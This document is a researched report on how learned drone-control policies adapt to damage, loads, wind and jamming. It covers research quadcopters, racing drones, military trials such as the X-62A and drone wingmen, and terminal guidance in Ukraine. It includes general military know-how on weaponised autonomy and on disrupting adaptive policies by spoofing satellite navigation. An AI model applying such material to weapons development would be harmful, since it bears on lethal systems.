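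The student's observations don't identify the drone, so it can match 1,000 different teachers only by inferring the relevant physics from the drone's behaviour. To check whether it does, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers. On flights not used for the fitting, the formula accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Its typical error was about 0.2, and the ratio ranged from 1.5 to 5 in training.

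According to Eschmann and colleagues, the policy adapts to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds, which probably means at least tens of milliseconds. Each time step in their training lasted 10 milliseconds, and the simulated motors had time constants of 30 to 100 milliseconds when speeding up, so a new command takes a few steps to have much effect that the network could learn from. The estimate also keeps improving after it is roughly right.

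### Ten real drones and one policy

In the RAPTOR experiments, the same network flew ten real drones without retraining. The drones weighed from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and had different motors, propellers and flight controllers. On a figure of eight that took 5.5 seconds per loop, the average distance from the intended path ranged from 17 to 29 centimetres. A policy trained specially for one of the drones had an error of 17 centimetres on that loop, only slightly less than the general policy's 19.

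Many of these tests lay inside the training range, which was very wide. Simulated drones weighed between 20 grams and 5 kilograms, with a maximum thrust of 1.5 to 5 times their weight. Eschmann and colleagues also deliberately left that range:

| Test | Training range | Inside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine real drones with rigid frames | 20 g to 5 kg, thrust 1.5 to 5 times weight | Yes | Stable, followed figures of eight |
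| Real drone with a flexible frame | Rigid frames only | No | Stable, followed figures of eight |
| One, two or three propellers swapped for a different type | Four identical rotors | No | Stable, followed set paths |
| Policy switched on in mid-air at 4.5 m/s | Training flights ended above 2 m/s | No | Recovered |
| Simulated drone with thrust 12 times its weight | At most 5 times | No | Stable, but with a large height error |

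The propeller test is the most relevant to damage. The policy had never flown a drone whose rotors differed from one another, yet it coped with up to three mismatched rotors. However, the result for the very powerful simulated drone shows that performance gets worse the further a drone's characteristics are from the training range. When the researchers limited that drone's thrust to 5 times its weight, it followed its path very well.

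They also hit a hovering drone from below with a tool, tilting it by more than 90 degrees. It lost height and then recovered. When they rested the tool on top of a drone, the policy compensated for the extra weight and the drone returned to the right height. Outdoors, one of the larger drones flew at up to 10 metres per second in a wind of about 7 metres per second with gusts of 10. It is harder to say whether wind was within the training range, because the simulator applied random pushes to the drone but did not model air drag.

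The same drone hovered with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles attached, which doubled its weight. If its listed thrust-to-weight ratio of about 3.2 is for the unloaded drone, the load reduced the ratio to about 1.6, near the lower end of the training range.

Eschmann and colleagues measured tracking errors and filmed the disturbances, but they don't report how many attempts they made or how many ended in a crash. Their experiments are good evidence that one small network can fly very different drones, even after some damage, but they don't establish how often it would fail.

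In real flight, some of the drones bobbed up and down. The researchers could reproduce this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurement by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The policy relies heavily on changes in velocity to identify what kind of drone it is flying, so a late measurement can cause errors about both the drone and its motion. The researchers reduced the problem by blending in accelerometer readings. In their experience, delays like this in the drone's software mattered much more than errors in the simulated mass or thrust.

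### Mass changes and a weakened rotor

RAPTOR holds a position or follows a given path. A damaged drone may need a different path, such as one with a wider turn. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies that choose their own path through a series of waypoints and adapt it to the drone's state.

Instead of a recurrent network, they used a context encoder. This is a second network that looks at a collection of recent steps, each consisting of an observation, a command, the reward and the next observation. For every step it produces a guess at z, six numbers that describe the current physics, together with a variance that expresses how uncertain the guess is. It then combines the guesses by giving more weight to the more certain ones. For each of the six numbers,

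1/σ² = Σ 1/σₙ²

μ = σ² Σ μₙ/σₙ²

where μₙ and σₙ² are the guess and variance from step n, and μ and σ² are the combined ones. If one step suggests 1.0 with variance 1 and another suggests 2.0 with variance 0.25, the combined guess is 1.8 with variance 0.2. The policy receives z along with its usual observation. As in RAPTOR, the weights of both networks stay fixed in flight.

During training, two other networks use z to help predict the drone's next movement and the reward, and the encoder learns to make those predictions accurate. This forces z to carry information about the drone's mass or the strength of its rotors.

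Zhou and colleagues trained one policy for changes in mass and another for the loss of thrust on one rotor, so neither had to deal with both at once. The mass policy trained on drones of 250 to 500 grams. In simulation, they compared it with a policy trained with domain randomisation over the same range, and with four specialists, each trained for a single mass. These are the times in seconds on a track with one very sharp turn:

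| Policy | 260 g | 330 g | 440 g | 550 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that mass | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 2.12 |
| Domain randomisation | 2.63 | 2.53 | 1.85 | 3.07 |
| MAVEN | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.13 |

The adaptive policy was almost as fast as the specialists at every mass. The randomised policy took about 70 per cent longer with the lightest drone because it used high throttle less often than the drone could have handled, showing the same caution as in the braking example. The specialists coped poorly with other masses. For example, the one for 260 grams crashed at 440 and 550 grams.

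The thrust-loss tests used 100 random tracks at each level of damage. MAVEN, the adaptive policy, and the randomised policy were both trained on losses of up to 50 per cent, while the standard policy was trained only on an undamaged drone. The standard policy completed 69 per cent of tracks at a 30 per cent loss, 11 per cent at a 45 per cent loss, and none at a 60 per cent loss. The randomised policy completed more than 96 per cent at losses up to 45 per cent, but only 31 per cent at a 60 per cent loss, which was outside its training range. MAVEN completed nearly all tracks within the training range and more than 70 per cent at a 60 per cent loss.

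Inside the training range, domain randomisation was about as reliable as adaptation, and the main gain from adapting was speed. Adaptation greatly improved survival only outside that range, and even there it failed on more than a quarter of the tracks, assuming "over 70 per cent" means less than 75. The randomised policy also had no memory beyond its previous command. Zhou and colleagues did not include a recurrent policy like RAPTOR's, which would have been a stronger baseline.

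The researchers report nine real flights, all successful and all using the adaptive policies. In three of them, the same drone flew a track of seven waypoints at 330, 440 and 550 grams without landing in between, as the researchers attached magnets to it while it hovered. The heaviest load brought the drone to 66.7 per cent above its initial mass, slightly above the training maximum of 500 grams. The real flights took 1 to 8 per cent longer than the simulated ones.

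For the other six flights, the researchers replaced one propeller with a smaller one, which cut that rotor's thrust by roughly 30, 45 or 70 per cent. They flew two tracks at each level of thrust loss. The two smaller losses were inside the training range, and the largest was well outside it.

A short calculation shows how severe a 70 per cent loss is. To hover level without spinning, a four-rotor drone needs each rotor to lift a quarter of its weight. At full power, each rotor on this drone could lift 3.5 times its share. After losing 70 per cent, the weak one could lift 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 times its share, which leaves almost nothing for manoeuvres. At a loss of more than about 71 per cent, no controller could keep the drone level and stop it from spinning. (The researchers measured the loss at hovering thrust, so the exact figure at full power may be a little different.)

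The policy's speed in this state is impressive, but it made only two such flights. A policy that succeeds 70 per cent of the time would complete both about half the time, so the real flights do not show that it did better than in simulation.

The tests also gave the policy time to detect the change, since the propeller was already the wrong size at take-off and the magnets were attached during a hover. A propeller that breaks in a fast turn would be harder for this design in particular, because the encoder ignores the order of the steps it receives, and just after the break most of those steps would still be data from an intact drone. If the drone keeps the last 256 steps, as the training program did, it needs 2.6 seconds at 100 steps a second to replace them all. The two real flights with added mass lasted only 3.2 and 3.5 seconds. The policy would probably start to adapt well before all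 the old steps were replaced, but these experiments did not measure how soon.

### Changing the controller during the flight

Neural-Fly, an earlier design published by O'Connell, Shi and colleagues in 2022, adapts to wind by changing part of its controller. A conventional controller flies the drone, rather than a learned policy as in RAPTOR and MAVEN, and the learned part estimates the aerodynamic force missing from the controller's model of the drone. Zhou and colleagues credit Neural-Fly with stable flight in strong and rapidly changing winds.

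The idea is to separate what all winds have in common from what is particular to the present one:

f = φ(x) · a

Here f is the unexplained force, x is the state of the drone, and φ is a neural network that the designers train in advance on flights in various winds. The coefficients a are different for each wind, and the drone adjusts them while flying. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

a ← a + η φ(x) (f_measured − φ(x) · a)

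so the coefficients move in whichever direction would have made the last prediction better, and η sets how far they move.

Suppose φ is 2, a starts at 0 and the wind pushes with a force of 3 newtons. With η at 0.1, the predicted force rises from 0 to 1.2, then to 1.92 and 2.35 newtons, and the error shrinks by 40 per cent each time. With η at 0.6, the prediction jumps to 7.2 newtons after one update, then swings further and further from the true force. A controller that learns too fast can therefore become dangerous even when its measurements are perfect. When measurements are noisy, a high η also makes it react to the noise. Real designs use more careful update rules but involve the same trade-off between speed and stability.

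Neural-Fly resembles history-based adaptation in that its coefficients, like the six numbers in MAVEN and the 16 in RAPTOR, describe present conditions and change in flight. In Neural-Fly, an engineer has written the rule for updating them and can analyse it, whereas in MAVEN and RAPTOR the rule is part of a trained network.

A more radical approach would keep training all of a policy's weights during the mission. The network would then no longer be the one that passed the tests, and mathematical proofs about small networks generally assume fixed weights. Reinforcement learning also improves by making mistakes, and a single drone in flight can survive only a few. RAPTOR and MAVEN avoid both problems by doing all the trial and error in simulation. But they can adapt only in ways that training prepared them for, and no published test has compared them in flight with Neural-Fly to measure how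 much this limits their performance in a strong wind.

### Racing as a test of reliability

Drone races are a different kind of test because the physics stays much the same from lap to lap, but the drone flies at its limits, where small errors lead to crashes. Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first system to beat champion pilots. Its designers trained it in simulation, and its best lap was half a second faster than any human's, according to UZH's *Challenge Accepted*. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, they also used measurements from an external motion-tracking system to learn a correction for the drone's errors in sensing its own position. The races took place in a flight laboratory, and TU Delft later pointed out that the researchers controlled the conditions, the hardware and the track.

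TU Delft's drone, which Bahnam and colleagues describe, had fewer advantages when it raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers built the drones and chose the track, which had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. Each drone had only one camera and its motion sensors, and the teams could not measure the track precisely. Drones and human pilots flew two laps.

The MonoRace policy relies on domain randomisation. It has no recurrent memory, but it observes the speed of each motor. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions and named each after its best time, so M16 finished in just over 16 seconds and M23 in just over 23. For M23, they varied nearly all physical parameters by 50 per cent either way and gave no extra reward for flying faster than 10 metres per second. For M16, they varied some important parameters, such as motor thrust, by only 15 per cent.

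The faster versions were less dependable. M23 completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent) on a track it had trained for, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 75 to 96 per cent. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven. In that event, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest run counted, so a few crashes were acceptable in exchange for a quick lap. A drone that flies a mission once would need to put reliability ahead of speed.

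Bahnam and colleagues flew each version 100 times in simulation with parameters varied by 30 per cent, and every version succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. This is close to M23's 88.4 per cent success rate in real flights, but only by coincidence, because the simulated crashes came from unlucky combinations of physical parameters, while most of the real failures came from hardware and unfinished development work.

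M17 crashed in two of its seven flights, both times from a cause that the simulator did not include. Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and the sensor then produced wildly wrong readings. The drone's estimate of its position drifted, and it hit a gate. The mechanism of the crashes is much better evidence than their number that the simulator had missed something, because a policy that fails 10 per cent of the time has about a one-in-seven chance of crashing at least twice in seven flights.

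The team solved the problem with an ordinary rule that replaces the measured acceleration with the prediction from a model of the drone whenever the two differ too much. M17 then completed all three of its remaining flights.

Two other faults affected the camera. Its cable bent under acceleration and touched other components, causing interference that corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in each of ten flights. The drone completed the track with half of its images corrupted, mainly because conventional software discarded the bad measurements. It crashed on the flight with 75 per cent corruption, and on another when the camera failed completely. Crashes also tended to shift the flexible camera mount by a few degrees. After such a shift, the team flew one of the safer versions around the track, and a program on the ground adjusted the assumed camera angles until the gates in the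 images matched their known positions.

Most of the drone's resilience to these surprises came from engineers finding the cause and writing a remedy, sometimes after a crash. The learned policy did tolerate changed physics. During the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes went beyond the 30 per cent range used in the simulated tests, and the drone kept flying. But this was a single lap that Bahnam and colleagues selected for its speed, so it doesn't show how often the policy can survive such deviations.

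### The finals of 2025 and 2026

In Abu Dhabi, the TU Delft drone went on to win a knockout tournament against three human champions. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The results list no time for either human opponent, presumably because neither finished. Humans who finished other heats took, for example, 19.14 and 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster. The results don't show that autonomous drones are reliable, though, because at least two from other teams went out in the quarter-finals without a finishing time.

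Neither the drone nor the human pilot has a finishing time for the final. Bahnam and colleagues and TU Delft both report that the drone won, and the official announcement, ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, describes the drone as "outpacing" the human. None of the three sources explains how the organisers picked a winner. They may have compared how far each competitor got, but that is a guess. The drone's tournament victory is not in doubt, but the final should not count as a completed flight in any estimate of its reliability.

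At the next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final. Kim is a world champion in first-person-view racing, in which pilots steer by the picture from the drone's camera. The drone had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). TII's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean, controlled lines behind it. The drone flew faster laps but occasionally crashed, and the score was 4–4 after eight races. In the ninth, the drone clipped a gate while Kim was ahead and did not recover, according to DroneDJ (2026).

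This was a different drone with different software, so the result is not evidence against MonoRace. It does illustrate that every kind of adaptation described above is limited by the time and room needed to recover. The RAPTOR drone that tipped past 90 degrees had space to lose some height. If a racing drone at 28 metres per second needs half a second to regain control after hitting a gate, it travels up to 14 metres, and on a track full of gates it may well hit something else before it recovers.

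### Changed physics and tactical surprises

These experiments are good evidence that a small network can adjust to a changed load, a weaker rotor or a moderate wind quickly enough to keep a drone flying. They provide very little evidence about how a drone would respond to a new threat. RAPTOR observes the drone's position, tilt, velocity and rate of rotation relative to a target, and MAVEN also observes the next two waypoints. Neither has any input that could represent a radar or another aircraft, so a threat would affect their commands only after it had physically disturbed the drone.

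Extra inputs alone would not be enough for the policy to respond to a threat. A heavier drone should still go to the same place, so the policy only has to find new commands to get there. After a threat appears, the drone may need a different destination, or may have to accept more risk to reach the same one. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to a change in the reward. Eschmann and colleagues say their method currently handles only changes in the drone's physics, and they leave changes in the reward to future work.

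An opponent could disrupt these policies by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation, which usually supplies part of an outdoor drone's velocity estimate. A 30-millisecond delay in that estimate was enough to make RAPTOR bob up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues mention satellite drift as a likely source of trouble. If a policy infers the drone's state from its apparent movements, a false velocity could look like a change in weight or thrust and cause the policy to correct for damage that does not exist. MAVEN's real flights did not test for this, since an indoor motion-capture system supplied accurate positions throughout.

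An opponent who is jamming the drone can also respond to the adaptation, by waiting until the policy has adjusted and then changing the signal again. The last few seconds of flight can therefore be a worse guide to the next few than they are when the disturbance stays the same, as with the weight of a magnet stuck to the drone.

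## Military flight trials and wartime use

The research drones that adapted to a weak rotor or an extra load had no opponent. Military trials are closer to the situation RAND had in mind because other aircraft may react to the drone, and in wartime the enemy also jams its signals and shoots at it. But armed forces and manufacturers publish much less about their failures than university laboratories do. They also use "autonomy" to describe aircraft that follow hand-written rules, run a planner or use a learned policy, and only flights with a learned policy are evidence about learned reactions.

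### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

The clearest military example began in a simulator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Air Combat Evolution to develop software for dogfights and study whether pilots would trust it. In August 2020 it held a tournament in which programs from eight teams fought one another. Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program trained by reinforcement learning, which then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

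The contest suited the software because the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do, and the gun was the only weapon. The program often won by flying straight at the human and shooting very accurately as the two aircraft closed. Air Force training rules forbid such head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide.

DARPA next put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive positions and working up to head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. The agent chose its own manoeuvres, within rules and from starting positions set by people. Two safety pilots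 sat in the X-62A and could switch the agent off. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to do so during the dogfights and that the agents kept to the training rules.

In April 2024 DARPA announced that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights of the X-62A. Such rapid changes were acceptable because the aircraft has a conventional safety system between the experimental software and the flight controls. If the software exceeds a set limit, the ordinary F-16 flight controls take over, so engineers can replace an AI agent without proving that the new one will never make a mistake.

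Revising the agent between flights is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the flights harder to use as evidence of reliability. The 21 flights tested more than one version of the policy. If a team changes the agent after a bad flight, that flight's result no longer applies to the current agent, which may have flown only once or twice.

DARPA also declined to say how often the software won. The public therefore knows that learned agents can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without the safety pilots stepping in, but not how well the agents fought. In May 2024 the X-62A carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, as Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024). His willingness to fly shows that he had confidence in the aircraft and its safeguards, but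 the ride added only one more flight to the evidence about the policy.

### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will accompany its crewed fighters. The two prototypes are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Separate companies supply the mission software. According to the Air Force, Shield AI began semi-autonomous flight tests with the YFQ-44A, and RTX Collins began them with the YFQ-42A.

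In December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177As, jets the Navy normally uses as targets, in a test off California that mixed real and virtual aircraft, according to Shield AI (2026). NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) presents the test as a step towards coordinating several autonomous aircraft with crewed ones. Virtual opponents let testers expose a real drone to unexpected situations cheaply and safely, and repeat them exactly. But the drone receives the opponent's position as data, so such tests leave out an important part of the problem, which is finding a real aircraft with its own sensors.

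Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A in February 2026 and completed all the test points needed to show that it worked with the aircraft, as Shield AI reported in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). In another test that month, the drone switched in mid-air from Hivemind to Anduril's own software and flew the same test points again, according to DroneXL (2026). Because the software can be changed so easily, the Air Force can replace a supplier without replacing the aircraft, but a good record with one company's software is weak evidence of how the drone would perform with another's.

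**Control from an F-22.** Crewed fighters flew alongside both prototypes in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", as D'Urso reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026). The drone's software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

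An earlier test with an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone standing in for the new ones, better shows what such directives might be. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* reports that the F-22 pilot could tell the drone to perform a tactical manoeuvre, change its waypoints, patrol an area or engage an airborne threat. A conventional autopilot can follow waypoints. To engage a threat, the drone must keep reacting to another aircraft, but a planner or a set of rules could do this too. The October test therefore showed that the pilot could hand over the details of flying, but not that a learned policy handled them.

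Shield AI says its Hivemind software flew several Air Force drones in formation on 26 October 2026 (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drones also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Flying in formation requires quick corrections whenever a neighbour moves, so the software must have made some, but conventional controllers can also keep a formation.

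Hivemind may use learned policies in combat, since Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of DARPA's tournament, in 2021. The purchase is weak evidence, because a large software system can contain a learned policy for dogfights and still use ordinary code to keep its distance from the next aircraft. Outsiders cannot tell which part was running in October.

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Before the test, the Air Force flew the drone with an inert missile attached to check its handling, then tested in a simulated environment whether the drone carried out the operator's commands exactly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts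 live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

A human made the decision to fire, and the Air Force says one always will. The drone carried out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", according to General Dale White, who oversees the programme. The test succeeds when the aircraft does exactly what somebody specified beforehand, which is the right goal for a weapon release but almost the opposite of reacting to an unexpected condition. The Air Force's chief of staff declined to give more details, citing operational security (Breaking Defense, 2026). The YFQ-42A later fired the same type of missile from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026).

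| Flight trial | What people directed | What was automatic | Did a learned policy choose the reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Starting positions and rules, with safety pilots aboard | Flying and choice of manoeuvres | Yes |
| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October 2026 | High-level tactical directives | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | Not established |
| Formation under Hivemind, October 2026 | Unclear | Formation flying and long-range tactics | Not established |
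| YFQ-44A missile firing, July 2026 | Decision to fire and limits on the drone | Firing sequence within those limits | Not established |

The Air Force planned to give the drones a harder test at Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, which Trevithick (2026) described in advance in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. Large exercises include many crewed aircraft whose pilots make their own decisions, so they are more likely to produce situations that the drones' developers did not arrange. Because the article was published before the exercise, it does not report how the drones performed. To assess how they handled unexpected conditions, the results would have to include how often the drones met something unplanned, what they did about it, and how often a human corrected them.

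Integrating the agents may be harder than making them. In Aerospace America, McMullen, who works on testing autonomous aircraft, says the real challenge has been connecting them to older hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind. TU Delft's racing team had a similar experience when its drone crashed because of an overloaded accelerometer and a bad camera cable.

### A learned interceptor with published failures

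A Dutch experiment is much smaller than the American trials but more informative about learned reactions. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026), a neural network flew a small aeroplane towards another that was trying to avoid it. The researchers describe every real-flight attempt with the final policy, including the failures.

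The interceptor was a model aeroplane with a wingspan of 1.7 metres and a camera in its nose. It used three pieces of software in sequence:

- A trained detector looked for a drone in the camera image and drew a box around it.
- A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, turned the boxes into an estimate of where the target was and how it was moving. It could continue this estimate for a while if the target disappeared from view.
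- The policy took the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty and the interceptor's own motion, and set the throttle and control surfaces about 50 times a second.

The system used a learned detector to recognise the target and a separate learned policy to fly the aircraft. The policy's commands went to the control surfaces uncorrected, though a human pilot could switch the policy off.

The policy was trained in simulation with proximal policy optimisation, which limits the incentive for large policy changes. Training began with slow, nearby targets and moved on to faster, more distant ones that manoeuvred in wind. The policy had to intercept 75 per cent of targets to pass each stage, but it never reached that rate in the hardest stage it encountered.

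The researchers compared the policy in simulation with two conventional methods. Pure pursuit keeps the nose pointed at the target. Proportional navigation turns the interceptor according to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. Both used the same detector model and filter as the policy, so the comparison isolates the choice of how to fly. The table shows the results for the policy and pure pursuit:

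| Simulated condition | Learned policy | Pure pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Target accelerating strongly | 78% | 62% |
| Approach from head-on | 57.6% | 34.0% |
| Approach at 45 degrees | 47.2% | 29.2% |
| Target flying straight at 20 m/s | 70.2% | 91.8% |

The policy reacted better to targets that changed their motion, which is the main reason to use such a policy. Proportional navigation intercepted only 54 per cent of the strongly accelerating targets. However, it did better than the policy at 45 degrees, and pure pursuit did far better against fast targets that flew straight. The policy had trained on target speeds of only up to 12 metres per second along each axis, so the 20-metre-per-second target was partly outside its training range. Most training approaches had also been from behind, where the policy intercepted 83.3 per cent of targets.

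The results in real flight were mixed:

| Target in real flight | Attempts | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed virtual target | 6 | 5 |
| Moving virtual target | 8 | 4 |
| Real aeroplane | 6 | 3 |

For the virtual targets, a program calculated where an aeroplane would appear in the camera image and gave the filter the corresponding box. This separated the policy's performance from the detector's. It also made the task easier, since the target was never lost while it was in view.

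In two of the five successes against the fixed target, the human pilot switched from the policy to the autopilot's stabilised mode just before the interceptor reached the target, and it then flew through without further input from him. Counting these as successes is still reasonable, because the policy had already lined the aircraft up. The researchers trained more than 120 policies during the project and stopped developing new ones once this policy had succeeded against the fixed target. Because those first flights helped to select the policy, the later results are a fairer test of it.

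Intercepting the moving virtual target meant passing within 3 metres of it. Two attempts missed, at 5.6 and 7.3 metres. In another two, the interceptor steered away and the pilots gave up. Van Hamersveld and colleagues think the filter had produced an unreasonable position estimate, unlike any in the policy's training. Something similar happened in simulation when the target started far away. Even a good policy can therefore react wrongly when it is given a bad estimate.

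The real target was a second aeroplane of the same type. It followed a rectangular route at a height of 90 metres while its pilot tried to evade the interceptor. People aimed the interceptor, confirmed that the detector had found something and switched on the policy. They switched the policy off when the aircraft came close, to avoid a collision.

This makes success harder to define than it was against the virtual target. From the video, the researchers estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres for the three interceptions, all more than the 3-metre limit used before. The aircraft probably came closer than these images show, but the target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so the researchers could not measure the closest distance. The three successes show that the policy could follow an evading aeroplane to within a few metres, but not that it would have passed within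 3 metres each time.

In one failure against the real aeroplane, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the people on the ground also mistook for the target. After the detections stopped, the interceptor continued to chase the filter's estimate. The training simulator had included missing detections but no false ones.

The behaviour that caused this failure helped in a successful attempt, when the interceptor kept going through at least 1.7 seconds without detections and found the target again. The policy received no information that reliably distinguished a real target that had briefly disappeared, which it should keep pursuing, from a target that was never there. Faster reactions would therefore not have helped.

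The researchers also found faults unrelated to the opponent. An earlier version of the policy received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In simulation this number was always small, but in flight the program ran continuously while the pilot switched its control on and off. The number grew far beyond anything in training, and the policy behaved unpredictably until the researchers removed this input. After the flight tests, they discovered a simulator error that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy could fly a real aeroplane despite this, which is encouraging, but it is a concern that such a large error went unnoticed until after the tests.

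The policy also swung the rudder back and forth for no obvious reason, more strongly when its estimated distance to the target was large. The researchers tested several explanations, including that the movement helped the policy find a lost target, but the tests supported none of them. In simulation, replacing the rudder commands with those of a conventional controller made no significant difference to the interception rate. The movement may be harmless, but an engineer approving the aircraft would want to know why it happens.

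These flights were far easier than the task that motivated them. Van Hamersveld and colleagues want to stop Shahed-type attack drones, which can fly at more than 250 kilometres per hour, or about 69 metres per second. A real Shahed would have outrun their interceptor, which had an estimated top speed of 40 metres per second. The researchers assumed that the target aeroplane in the experiment flew at about 15 metres per second. The experiment is still good evidence that a learned policy can react to an evading aircraft.

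### Guidance after jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia use small drones on a larger scale than any trial could. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video. The radio link often fails near the target because the enemy jams it or the drone descends behind hills or buildings. Some crews avoid the problem by connecting the drone to the pilot with a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. Others use terminal guidance, in which software on the drone takes over for the last part of the flight.

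In a typical design, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the picture is still good. The software then tracks that target from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

This kind of guidance does not need a learned policy. A neural network may recognise a vehicle in the image, while a conventional rule such as pure pursuit does the steering. The network only locates the vehicle, and its designers can test it on labelled pictures, whereas a learned policy chooses actions that affect what the drone will see next. A high success rate at locating vehicles is not evidence of how well a policy chooses actions. Makers often advertise both simply as AI.

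Van Hamersveld and colleagues describe cheap four-rotor interceptors, which attack other drones, as battle-proven, but note that people still steer most interceptors by hand in the final approach.

The designers added terminal guidance because they expected jamming to cut the link, so jamming is a poor example of an unexpected condition. A better test of reaction would be a target that drives behind a house after the link is lost, or a decoy next to the real vehicle. A simple tracker may lose the target or follow the wrong one, and the pilot can no longer correct the error.

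### Success rates without a common denominator

Published estimates suggest that terminal guidance makes strikes much more likely to succeed. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London found in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones fail to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill.

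It is hard to know how far these figures agree, because a success rate depends on which flights count as attempts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Forty crash or fall to jamming on the way, and another 20 arrive but cannot lock on to a target. The remaining 40 lock on, and 30 of them hit:

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Hits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a drone | 100 | 30 | 30% |
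| Reaching the target area | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Locking on to a target | 40 | 30 | 75% |

All three rates describe the same 100 drones. A manufacturer could accurately advertise 75 per cent, while a commander deciding how many drones to order should use 30 per cent. Neither rate measures what the guidance contributed after the link failed. Measuring that would require counting only the flights that lost the link and comparing them with similar flights without the guidance.

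Armies do not hand out new equipment at random, which also complicates the comparison between drones with and without terminal guidance. If the best units receive the guided drones first, some of the improvement comes from their pilots, maintenance and knowledge of the enemy. Crews may also save the guided drones for targets that stand out clearly in the camera image, which would make the software look better than it is, or use them where jamming is worst, which would make it look worse.

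Even allowing for all this, I expect a real benefit, since a drone that can continue its mission without its link has an obvious advantage over one that cannot.

 The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the published ranges cannot settle it.

### Reported failures and lost aircraft

Reports of failures have a similar weakness. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed and others missed their targets. That autumn, the *Financial Times* reported that the Virtus, an attack drone from the German start-up Stark, had failed to hit a target in four attempts during trials with British and German forces.

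Four misses in four attempts would worry any buyer, but the fault could have been in the airframe, battery, satellite navigation, camera or tracking software, or the crew could have made a mistake. Unless investigators find the cause, the failures are not evidence for or against learned policies. By contrast, the team behind the Delft racing drone could trace its crashes to particular faults and correct them.

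In war, investigators can rarely examine the drone or its full flight data afterward. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds, and one that misses usually comes down on ground the enemy controls. Jamming that cuts the control link can also stop the drone from sending its flight data, so the record may end just when the onboard software takes over. Another drone may film the attack, but its video can show only whether the attack succeeded, not what the software detected or why the drone turned.

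The available videos and reports are also selectively released. Units and manufacturers have good reasons to publish hits, while armies keep failures secret because the enemy could learn from them. Critics and competitors may have reasons to share failures. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from even a large collection of these cases, because the number of missing flights is unknown.

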